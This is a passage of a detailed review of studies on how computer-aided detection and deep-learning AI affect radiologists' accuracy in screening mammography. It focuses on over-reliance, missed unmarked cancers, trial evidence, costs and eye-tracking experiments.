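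Lehman and colleagues were concerned by this result and mentioned Taplin's finding on unmarked lesions as relevant, but they warned that the result needed caution because it came from a subgroup. The upper end of the interval is very close to 1, which would mean no difference. For a starting sensitivity of 89.6%, the interval corresponds to a loss of between 0.3 and 18 percentage points.

The estimate was also based on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At their miss rate with CAD, the radiologists would have missed about 38, a difference of roughly 14 cancers.

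Missing marks alone are unlikely to have caused a loss of 6.3 percentage points. If CAD left 10% of cancers unmarked, readers' recall rate for those cancers would have had to fall by 63 points, far more than in the 2004 experiment. If readers also recalled fewer of the cancers that CAD marked incorrectly, and a quarter of all cancers had no correct mark, as in the HTA trial, the loss on that quarter would still have had to be 25 points, with no gain on the rest. The trial found a loss of 2.3 points. Either chance exaggerated the estimate or something else contributed to the loss.

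A stricter decision criterion explains little of the difference either. The 107 radiologists recalled 9.3% of healthy women when they used CAD and 10.4% when they did not. By the signal detection calculation used above for the 2004 experiment, this stricter criterion would have lowered their sensitivity by only about one percentage point. The rest would be a loss of discriminability, which could happen if readers searched less carefully or if the cancers in the group read with CAD were harder to see.

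### One reader with CAD or two without

In Britain, researchers were still asking whether CAD could replace the second reader. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Her team randomly assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or in both ways, in a ratio of 1:1:28. The team could therefore compare the two methods on the same films for nearly all the women.

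Two readers detected 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD detected 198, among the women whose films were read both ways. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD.

This is strong evidence that the two procedures performed about equally well at those centres. It does not show whether CAD helped or harmed the single reader, because no group had one reader working without CAD. Single readers with CAD did nearly as well as two readers, so the marks may have helped them overall, but they could still have missed unmarked cancers they would have recalled without CAD.

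Gilbert and colleagues later examined the prompts. AuntMinnie reports that, of 201 cancers for which the team knew what CAD had marked, the single reader recalled 160. CAD had correctly marked 16 of the 41 missed cancers, but the reader dismissed those marks. The other 25, most of the misses, must have had no mark or marks only in the wrong place. The same person did not also read the mammograms without CAD, so these figures cannot separate the effect of missing marks from the difficulty of detecting the cancers.

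### Other explanations for missed cancers

Facilities that used CAD differed from those that did not. In Lehman's study, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. Breast density was missing from the records for 14% of the mammograms read with CAD and 40% of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for ethnicity and several other characteristics, but they acknowledged that radiologists might have used CAD more for difficult mammograms. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD does not solve this, because radiologists often used CAD at one site and worked without it at another, where the patients and the routine may have differed.

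False marks could also tire readers. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, cites a study in which the radiologist rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD reveals one extra cancer per thousand women. The radiologist would have to act on that one mark while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Nishikawa and colleagues made a similar calculation in *AJR*, quoted by Health Imaging. If radiologists recognise only a third of the correct marks on cancers they have missed, they may read several thousand mammograms before CAD helps them. This fatigue could make sensitivity lower than it would be without CAD if sorting through marks takes attention away from the rest of the film.

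Some busy readers may have skipped the required unaided look and gone straight to the marks. Unmarked cancers would then be the most likely to be missed, even if the reader drew no conclusion from the absence of a mark. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, give some reason to suspect this. Twenty radiologists and trainees took an average of 127 minutes to read 100 cases without CAD and 104 minutes with it. A reader who completes a full search and then checks the marks should take longer with CAD. However, each set mixed cases with and without CAD, so it is unclear how the team could time the two conditions separately. Sensitivity rose slightly with CAD, but not significantly.

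Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms, which found that CAD had no overall effect, good or bad, on radiologists' interpretations. As in the HTA trial, opposite effects could have averaged out, but the result does not support the idea that CAD caused a large general loss.

### Evidence in CAD's favour

Several prospective studies found more cancers with CAD. Jung and colleagues put the reported increases in detection at between 4.7% and 19.5%. In the usual design, the radiologist reads each case without CAD and then immediately reviews the marks. *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used this design for 21,349 mammograms. The design counts the cancers that radiologists notice because of the marks. Like Freer and Ulissey's study, it cannot reveal any cancers that radiologists missed on the first look because they knew the marks would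 follow.

Gromet's 2008 review of 231,221 mammograms avoids that problem by comparing separate periods. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that single readers were more sensitive with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford double reading, whereas CAD was widely available and seemed to offer comparable benefit. Imaging Technology News compared his results with those of Fenton's 2007 study, which it criticised for using software nearly ten years old. Gromet's study had almost four times as many readings with CAD as Fenton's, from nine radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience in mammography.

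The criticism of the 2007 study was fair, but the later studies weaken it. Fenton's 2011 study had more than six times as many cancers read with CAD, and Lehman's used digital images and more recent software. Lehman and colleagues also repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no improvement. Gromet's nine radiologists may have used CAD better than average, or other things may have changed at their practice between the periods. Even if CAD produced a net gain there, it could also have caused a smaller loss on unmarked cancers.

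A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, summarised by Lehman and colleagues, found that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly increasing the number of cancers detected. Together, the clinical studies make a large overall benefit unlikely. They neither confirm nor rule out that readers using CAD miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked, as Taplin's team found.

### Use and payment in the United States

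American clinics adopted CAD long before researchers had answered these questions. In 2001, three years after the FDA's approval, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. That year Congress required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised its payment for it. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

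Digital mammography made CAD easier to use because clinics no longer had to scan each film. The share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012 in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, the network of registries that supplied the data for Lehman's study.

Lehman and colleagues reported that Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20. They estimated the national cost at over $400 million a year. Medicare's direct share was more than $30 million a year, according to Health Imaging's *JNCI*. These figures exclude the cost of extra recalls and biopsies. Fenton's team included that cost in 2007 and estimated that nationwide use of CAD could add $550 million a year, or about 18%, to the cost of screening.

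Lehman and colleagues concluded that their results did not support continuing to pay extra for CAD. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary published with the study, Fenton called on Congress to end that coverage. He also argued that society should not invest widely in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice and justified their cost.

Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* that American radiologists still used CAD for more than 70% of screening examinations, although its overall benefit remained controversial. Their data came from a community facility in southern California where radiologists used a later version of the ImageChecker. Of 317 women with cancer who had earlier mammograms on file, 90 had a lesion on an earlier one that two reviewing radiologists judged visible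 enough to warrant recall. The original radiologists, who read those mammograms with CAD, had not recalled any of the 90 women.

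## Laboratory tests of over-reliance and its remedies, 2008 to 2024

In a laboratory, unlike in a clinical study, researchers can decide which cancers the software misses, how often it misses them and when its marks appear. Most participants in these experiments were students, because a test with rare cancers needs thousands of decisions and few radiologists have the time.

### Where people look when some targets have marks

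In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 people with no medical training during a simulated search in which an artificial CAD system marked some of the targets. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports that participants explored the images less completely with CAD than without it. They spent much more time on marked areas and less on the rest, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*. The marks helped them find marked targets, but they missed more of the unmarked ones. Drew told AuntMinnie that the gain and the loss roughly balanced, although the team had designed its CAD to be comparable to a good commercial system.

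These eye movements are direct evidence of reduced search, which the City University team had been unable to observe. They do not rule out downgrading, since someone can look straight at an unmarked target and dismiss it. The marks also appeared together with the image, so participants knew from the start which areas to favour, whereas screening readers were supposed to search the films before they saw any marks.

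*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports a later experiment on that first search. Fifty-two lay observers looked for clusters of microcalcifications in 100 synthetic images, with and without CAD. They covered less of each image before the CAD marks appeared than when no marks would follow. Covering less of an image does not always mean missing more, but the result contradicts the early assumption that people search as hard with CAD as without it.

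Eye-tracking studies of radiologists are less conclusive. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British study of colon scans in which CAD drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but also made them spend longer on each scan, possibly because they were looking at the marks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, notes that few researchers have measured how CAD displays change the way people search.

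### The Warwick experiments

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, studied CAD as part of the wider problem that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one experiment that Kunar cites, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people looking for something rare stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report it.

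In a 2017 study, Kunar and her colleagues trained people without medical experience to look for rare cancers in mammograms. Compared with searching without CAD, participants found more cancers when CAD marked them correctly, but missed more when it marked the wrong place or nothing at all. The team called this over-reliance, meaning that people depended on CAD instead of their own judgement.

Participants were also more likely to misidentify a mass when the mark was elsewhere. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, participants tended to call such cancers benign. This is evidence of downgrading, because they had seen the mass and misjudged it. The effect, which concerned misplaced marks rather than missing ones, appeared in only some of the laboratory's experiments.

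Kunar's later tests with rare cancers used a similar design. Each participant saw 1,000 mammogram images in a condition, of which 100 contained a cancer. The researchers made these 100 by pasting one of four cancerous masses into a random place on a normal mammogram. CAD marked the cancer correctly on 60 of them, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 normal images.

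Unlike in the HTA trial, the cancers that CAD missed were on average no harder to see than those it marked, because the same four masses appeared throughout. Any difference in detection between marked and unmarked cancers must therefore come almost entirely from the marks.

The design also made a missing mark informative. Only 20 of the 695 unmarked images (2.9%) contained a cancer, compared with 80 of the 305 marked ones (26%). By the calculation used earlier for the HTA trial, a missing mark cut the odds of cancer to 27% of their previous value, compared with 35% in the trial. Kunar had also told participants that any cancer would probably be marked. They therefore had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, and "over-reliance" may be too harsh a term for some of their behavior.

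### Changing when marks appear and warning people about them

The Warwick laboratory tried two kinds of remedy with these marks. The 2022 experiments changed when the marks appeared, and experiments published in 2023 changed what participants heard about CAD beforehand. The table shows how each change affected misses and false alarms (reports of cancer on normal images).

| Change | Images with cancer | Misses, correctly marked cancers | Misses, incorrectly marked cancers | Misses, unmarked cancers | False alarms |
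|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on request, not at once | 10% | More | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer |
| Marks after an unaided search, not at once | 10% | More | Fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mild warning, not mild praise | 50% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strong warning, not strong praise | 50% | No clear change | Fewer | No clear change | Fewer on marked images |
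| Strong warning, not strong praise | 10% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer on marked images |

None of the changes clearly helped participants find unmarked cancers. Each comparison involved only 20 to 40 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Twenty students, with an average age of 19, took part in the first timing experiment. In one session the marks appeared with the image. In the other, participants first decided whether there was a cancer and could then ask to see the marks. They asked on only 34% of images, and no more often when a cancer was present than when it was not. With marks on request, the share of cancers missed rose from 26% to 32%, but the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%.

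Kunar thought false alarms fell largely because participants saw fewer wrong marks. When participants did ask for CAD, wrong marks on normal images caused even more false alarms than in the automatic condition. Some participants were also barely searching. Kunar excluded one participant and 14% of the others' responses, nearly all of those responses because they came within a fifth of a second.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback had reported better results for CAD on request in 2020. Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls and could click on part of the display to get CAD advice. Kunar writes that providing CAD on request reduced the harm from incorrect CAD when targets were rare. The participants earned points for good performance, which may have led them to consult CAD more often. The study compared each type of display with no CAD but did not compare the two types with each other.

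In Kunar's second timing experiment, another 20 students always made an unaided decision before seeing the marks, the order the FDA requires. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared immediately, and made about as many false alarms. The improvement came from the incorrectly marked cancers. They missed more of the correctly marked ones, 11% compared with 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. The second look added about half a second to a first look of 1.25 seconds.

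Kunar suggested that participants did better on incorrectly marked cancers because a late mark persuaded them that CAD had found something they had missed. They did not have to show where the cancer was, so a participant who believed a false mark on a cancer image still scored a success. But if participants trusted late marks more, they should also have made more false alarms on marked normal images, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that participants found some of these cancers on the first look, before a mark elsewhere could distract them. This would also explain why the delay did not help with unmarked cancers, since those images had no mark to distract them.

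Kunar recommended showing marks after an unaided search in all clinics. But the advantage in her experiment depended on how often CAD failed, because delaying the marks helped with incorrectly marked cancers and hurt with correctly marked ones. Her averages imply that, if participants' behaviour stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once CAD correctly marked between 74% and 85% of cancers. The range depends on whether the overall miss rates give equal weight to each type of cancer or to each image. CAD correctly marked 60% in her experiment, about 75% in the HTA trial and around 90% in the earlier evaluation of R2's system.

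The three warning experiments involved 120 people, 40 in each. In each experiment, half the participants read a statement about CAD's benefits and half read one about its drawbacks. In the first experiment, the statement about drawbacks was a single sentence saying that CAD could cause people to miss a cancer, and it made no difference. The second and third experiments used a stronger version, which said that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often wrong, and that participants should ignore them.

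When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer incorrectly marked cancers, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.04). When only a tenth of the images contained one, this benefit disappeared, though the warning still reduced false alarms. The warning had no clear drawbacks. People who read it missed no more of the correctly marked cancers, and in the second experiment they spent about as long on each image (1.6 seconds, compared with 1.7 for those who read the praise).

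The comparison group had read that CAD was accurate and that they should use it, and no group received neutral instructions, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of warning people from the effect of encouraging them. The warning was also poorly suited to unmarked cancers, because someone who has decided to ignore marks can do so when one appears but has little to do differently when none does.

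### A written message in place of marks

A bright box on an image attracts attention whether or not the viewer trusts it, and it can cover the tissue underneath. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) therefore replaced these marks with a written message beside the mammogram. If over-reliance occurred only because the box attracted attention, removing the box should have eliminated it.

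Four experiments included 152 people in total. Each person saw 300 images, of which 30 contained a cancer. CAD indicated a cancer on 20 of those 30 images and on 90 of the 270 normal ones. In two experiments its message was definite ("Cancer Present"), and in the other two it was tentative ("Cancer Likely"). For each wording, one group saw no message on the remaining images and the other saw a message that a cancer was absent or not likely.

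Over-reliance persisted across the four experiments combined. Participants missed more cancers when CAD had not reported one, and made more false alarms when it had wrongly reported one. The effect on misses was larger when every image had a message, and participants also missed more cancers overall in those versions. On images where CAD had not reported a cancer, participants were less willing to report one if a message said that it was absent or unlikely than if there was no message, which suggests that such messages are more dangerous than giving none.

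Participants missed the fewest cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on images that CAD classified as suspicious. This version did not produce more false alarms than the others, and Patterson and Kunar recommended testing it in clinics.

The group that saw the tentative wording on only some images did not fit the pattern. Its members missed more cancers with the message than without it, and the researchers could not explain why.

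Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the difference in misses between cancers that CAD reported and cancers that it did not. A message that helped people find more of the reported cancers would increase this difference even if it did not make them miss more of the others. This may be why the definite wording produced more over-reliance than the tentative wording but also, in one version, the fewest misses. As Patterson and Kunar acknowledged, no group worked without CAD, so the experiments cannot show whether the lack of a report caused people to miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

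### Prompt size and CAD on request with mammogram readers

Later versions of the ImageChecker displayed larger prompts where the software found stronger evidence of cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) examined how eight experienced British readers responded to these prompts. The mammograms came from routine screening in 1996, and the analysis covered 315 women who had cancer then or developed it later, plus 861 women without cancer. To learn to dismiss false prompts, the readers had spent two months practising with CAD on sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%.

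Readers recalled 94% of women whose cancer had a large mass prompt and 71% of those whose cancer had a small one. For calcifications, prompt size made no significant difference to the recall of cancers. Larger prompts also went with more false recalls, with readers recalling 10% of normal cases with a large mass prompt and 5% of those with a small one. The software gave larger prompts to more suspicious areas, so readers might have recalled more of these women even if all the prompts had been the same size.

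In the same study, readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer had a correct prompt, about 25% (21 of 85) of those with prompts only in the wrong place, and 7% (8 of 108) of those with no prompt. The last two rates are calculated from the published counts. The order matches the 2004 experiment, but how visible the cancers were probably explains most of the difference. Nearly three quarters of the women were diagnosed after the 1996 screen, and many of their cancers would have been faint or invisible on the earlier film.

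Gilbert and colleagues argued that the 29 recalls made without a correct prompt showed that missing prompts had not misled the readers. But the same readers did not read these films without CAD, so nobody knows how many of the cancers they would have recalled unaided. Variable prompt size could not have helped with an unmarked cancer, because there was no prompt to enlarge.

In the Netherlands, Samulski and colleagues built a workstation that hid CAD findings until the reader clicked on a suspicious spot (*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, 2010). If CAD had marked that spot, the screen showed its outline and a score for how likely it was to be malignant. CAD findings elsewhere stayed hidden. The researchers intended this to help readers judge what they had already seen, and accepted that it would not reveal anything they had overlooked.

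Four screening radiologists and five other people with mammogram-reading skills read 120 cases with and without CAD. Forty of the cases contained a mass that the original screening had missed. Readers had to show where the cancer was, so a recall for the wrong reason did not count. With false recalls held below 10%, average sensitivity rose from 25.1% without CAD to 34.8% with it. The radiologists' sensitivity rose less than the others', from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one radiologist did worse with CAD. Reading took 85 seconds per case without CAD and 86 with it.

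Hiding the marks spared readers many false ones. On average, they left half of the 546 false regions unclicked. They also neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 correct regions, which ordinary prompts would have shown them.

CAD missed seven of the 40 cancers, and the overall gain does not show how readers did on those seven. Clicking could make a false negative more persuasive, because a reader who clicks on a doubtful spot and sees no prompt gets a negative result for that specific spot.

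Samulski and colleagues also averaged the score that readers had given each finding without CAD with CAD's own score, entering zero if CAD had no mark there. This rule downgraded every unmarked finding, including any cancer that CAD had missed, but average sensitivity still rose to 32.9%. For the radiologists it rose to 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they consulted CAD themselves. This supports the City University team's view that giving some weight to a missing mark can improve decisions on average, although it makes the cancers that CAD misses more likely to be missed by readers too.

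In 2013, Hupse and colleagues directly compared CAD on request with ordinary prompts and found CAD on request more effective for detecting masses. Kunar points out that cancer was common in their test set and that readers saw some of the mammograms more than once. The readers in the Hupse study also made limited use of CAD, as Kunar's students later did.

### Students and experienced readers

The main objection to the Warwick experiments is that students who spend minutes learning to recognise four masses are not comparable to professionals who have read mammograms for years. Kunar's students took 1.25 seconds for their first look at one image, while the radiologists in the Dutch study averaged 70 seconds to read a case without CAD. Students also have little skill to fall back on when CAD fails, and their mistakes harm no patients.

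Kunar's defence relies on the idea that experts and novices share basic search processes, for which she cites *How do radiologists use the human search engine?* (Wolfe, Evans and colleagues, 2016). There is good evidence for this with rare targets. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Kunar reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, and she considers this the same effect of rarity that appears in students.

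Radiologists and lay people also made similar mistakes about what CAD's output means. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested 28 radiologists, three of them mammography specialists, and 25 people without medical training. Participants learned how common cancer was, how often CAD was right and whether it had reported a cancer for a particular woman. They then estimated the probability that she had cancer, without seeing a mammogram. Both groups' estimates were much too high, by an average of 30 percentage points among the radiologists.

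Participants' estimates of cancer risk were too high even when CAD had found no cancer and they knew it never missed one, which made the correct answer zero. The similarity supports using lay people as substitutes, but overestimation does not fit the idea that people consciously treat a negative result as proof of safety. If a missing mark reassures readers, it may do so by changing where they look and how much evidence they require, rather than their explicit estimate of risk.

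More direct evidence comes from Zheng's and Taplin's studies, in which radiologists also did worse on abnormalities that CAD had not marked. The effect therefore extends beyond students, although it was small among the HTA trial's readers.

Experience may partly protect readers from over-reliance on CAD. Patterson and Kunar cite Hupse's work as suggesting that more experienced radiologists interact with CAD less. They warn against giving cases that CAD classifies as negative to junior staff, who would be more likely to miss an unmarked cancer if they depend on CAD more.

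## Radiologists working with deep-learning systems, 2019 to 2026

Older CAD software searched mammograms for features that its programmers had specified. In about 2019, it began to be replaced by deep-learning systems, neural networks that learn their own detection rules from large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes. Radiologists usually call these systems AI. Most give each region they mark a suspicion score, and many also score the whole case. Transpara, a widely studied system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores regions from 1 to 100 and cases from 1 to 10.

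### What a low score is worth

Because the output is a score, a clinic can choose the score at which the software shows a mark or raises an alarm. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports results for two such thresholds on digital screening mammograms in an American study. If only "elevated risk" counted as positive, the AI would have flagged 74.4% of the cancers and cleared 86.3% of the normal cases. The ImageChecker correctly marked about the same share of cancers in the HTA trial but left only about a fifth of normal cases unmarked. The comparison is rough because the trial's cancers were harder than average, but false alarms have clearly become much rarer.

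When "intermediate risk" also counted as positive, the AI picked out 94.0% of the cancers and would have recalled 41.8% of women. By the calculation used earlier for the HTA trial, a low-risk result at this threshold cuts the odds of cancer to about a tenth, while an unmarked case in that trial cut them to about a third. The researchers wrote that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results" in an annual screening programme, partly because the cancers the AI missed were usually small (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

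A low score from a deep-learning system is reliable on average, but much less so for cancers that readers find difficult. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of one system. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the readers had not found, the shares were 45.0% and 44.5%.

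If about 90% of women without cancer score below 10, a score below 10 from the older version cuts the odds of a cancer that readers would have found to about a seventh, but the odds of one that would have surfaced after screening (an interval cancer) only to about three fifths. The upgrade improved the software on cancers that readers were already finding, but not on those they were missing. Some interval cancers grow after the screen or never show on a mammogram, so no software could give all of them a high score.

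### Programmes that act on a low score

With older CAD, a missing mark had consequences only if a reader took it as reassurance. Some programmes now assign fewer readers to cases with low AI scores. In Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial, cases that scored 10 had two readers and those that scored 1 to 9 had one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of cases went to a single reader. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers ran the trial.

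Under this rule, a woman whose cancer scores low has no second reader who might notice what the first one overlooked. Her only reader may also search less carefully or dismiss a doubtful sign because of the score. She would lose the second reading even if the score had no effect on how the first reader worked.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal, based on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, to send only high-scoring cases to a radiologist for a second reading. Yao and Chae report that this could reduce human reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing one of two readers can cut the reading by at most half, so a 70% reduction implies that many low-scoring cases would have no human reader.

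Other arrangements keep a missing mark from discouraging a radiologist who is still searching. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's result, and any case with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this detected more cancers than double reading alone. It also required extra discussion, and the people at the meeting could still dismiss a case the AI had flagged.

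### Radiologists and wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the first study of how AI influences the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms. It gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that an AI had supposedly suggested. BI-RADS is the standard American scale, on which higher numbers generally mean more suspicion of cancer. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40 (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

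The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the five most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports these figures. Because they compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, and not with unaided reading, the differences combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

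The figures also combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low. A suggestion that is too high may lead a reader to recall a healthy woman, as a false mark can. Only a suggestion that is too low for a woman with cancer resembles a false-negative prompt, and with 12 wrong suggestions in total, there are few examples of each kind. Some wrong suggestions would make no difference to the woman, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision about recall.

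Even a category that is too low differs from a missing mark, because it is a definite statement about the case, like the written messages in the Warwick experiments. When a mark is missing, the reader has to infer such a statement. A category also mainly affects how the reader judges a finding, while a missing mark can affect whether the reader finds it. Dratsch and colleagues therefore showed that experienced radiologists can give way to a system's explicit assessment, but they did not measure what happens when the system marks nothing.

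A later study of six breast radiologists in Milan has the same limitation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues shifted 30% of an AI's categories by one step. When the AI's category appeared first, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they made their own assessment first, they changed a correct assessment to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

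The small difference casts doubt on the idea that an unaided first look protects readers, although the two measures are not equivalent. Some of the 65 errors made with the AI first would have happened anyway, because readers also make mistakes on their own. The changes in the other 61 readings are easier to attribute to the AI. Pesapane's team still recommended an unaided first reading, with a written record of it.

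Both rates fell by roughly half when the radiologists had heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they always read with heatmaps last, after seeing the same 200 cases twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Where radiologists look

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) is the first of two eye-tracking studies. Twelve screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 cases, half of them cancers, with and without the AI system Transpara.

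| Measure | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

With AI, the radiologists' fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) covered about a seventh less of the breast, and the radiologists spent the time they saved on the suspicious areas. This is direct evidence that experienced radiologists search less when using current software. Drew and colleagues had found the same pattern among people without medical training.

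Gommers and colleagues called this a more efficient search, and it was for these cases, since the radiologists' accuracy improved. The same behaviour would be harmful if a cancer lay in the part of the breast that radiologists no longer looked at. The averages do not show whether that happened, because they combine cancers the AI marked with any that it missed. The researchers noted that drawing readers' eyes to suspicious areas might raise concerns about automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

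### Cancers that the AI missed

A University of Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), examined cancers that AI had missed separately from those it had marked. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The screen showed a mark wherever Lunit's suspicion score was 10 or more out of 100. The team chose 40 cancers, of which Lunit had marked 26 correctly and missed 14, and 20 normal cases, of which Lunit had falsely marked 14.

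On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The odds of recall were 3.8 times higher without AI, compared with 3.2 times higher for the unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment.

Each of the ten readers probably recalled fewer of these cancers with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a *p*-value of 0.002. With ten readers, the paired test that Taib and colleagues used can produce an exact value that low only if all ten change in the same direction. The 2004 experiment was weaker because it compared two different groups of readers, while this study compared the same readers with and without AI.

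The reading with AI always came second, so any change in the readers over the six weeks between the readings would look like an effect of AI. There is some sign of a general change. The readers' median specificity on the 14 normal cases with false marks rose from 21% to 39%, although false marks would normally be expected to increase recalls.

An equal shift in strictness on the missed cancers would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, according to the signal detection calculation used above for the 2004 experiment. The remaining 12 points of the 32-point drop would then be due to something specific to the cancers Lunit missed. The calculation is crude because it uses medians and a few unusual cases.

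The AI may have caused the greater strictness. AuntMinnie describes a normal case on which Lunit placed two marks with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. A reader who sees a low score beside a doubtful area may take it as evidence that the area is harmless. If so, a low-scoring mark can reassure readers much as a missing mark does, whereas the ImageChecker's original prompts could not.

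The eye tracking suggests that the readers searched a little less with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team attributed undetected lesions to reduced search and found that correct AI output had not altered the readers' fixations. The latter finding counts against the idea that the readers were simply less thorough the second time. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers they had recalled before. Some of the loss probably came from readers downgrading lesions they did look at, and sorting the misses by Kundel's types of error could show how much.

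Lunit's errors were also far more common in the study than in practice. It missed 35% of the cancers and falsely marked 70% of the normal cases, and the readers had little experience working with AI. The study is good evidence that readers do worse on cancers that Lunit missed under these conditions, but weak evidence of how much worse they would do in a clinic. The 14 cancers may also include some where Lunit marked the wrong place, so the figure may not be specific to images without marks.

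Readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, so Taib and colleagues advised vendors to minimise missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. These aims conflict in any given system. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned in an editorial published with the study that readers used to a good system might not notice if a software update made it worse. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

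Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the Nottingham result with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He argues that the results differ because of who was reading with the AI. The choice of cases explains the difference at least as well, since the Nottingham study's 32-point fall applies only to cancers the AI missed, while the later study's gain is for cancers overall.

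### A second reader who follows the AI

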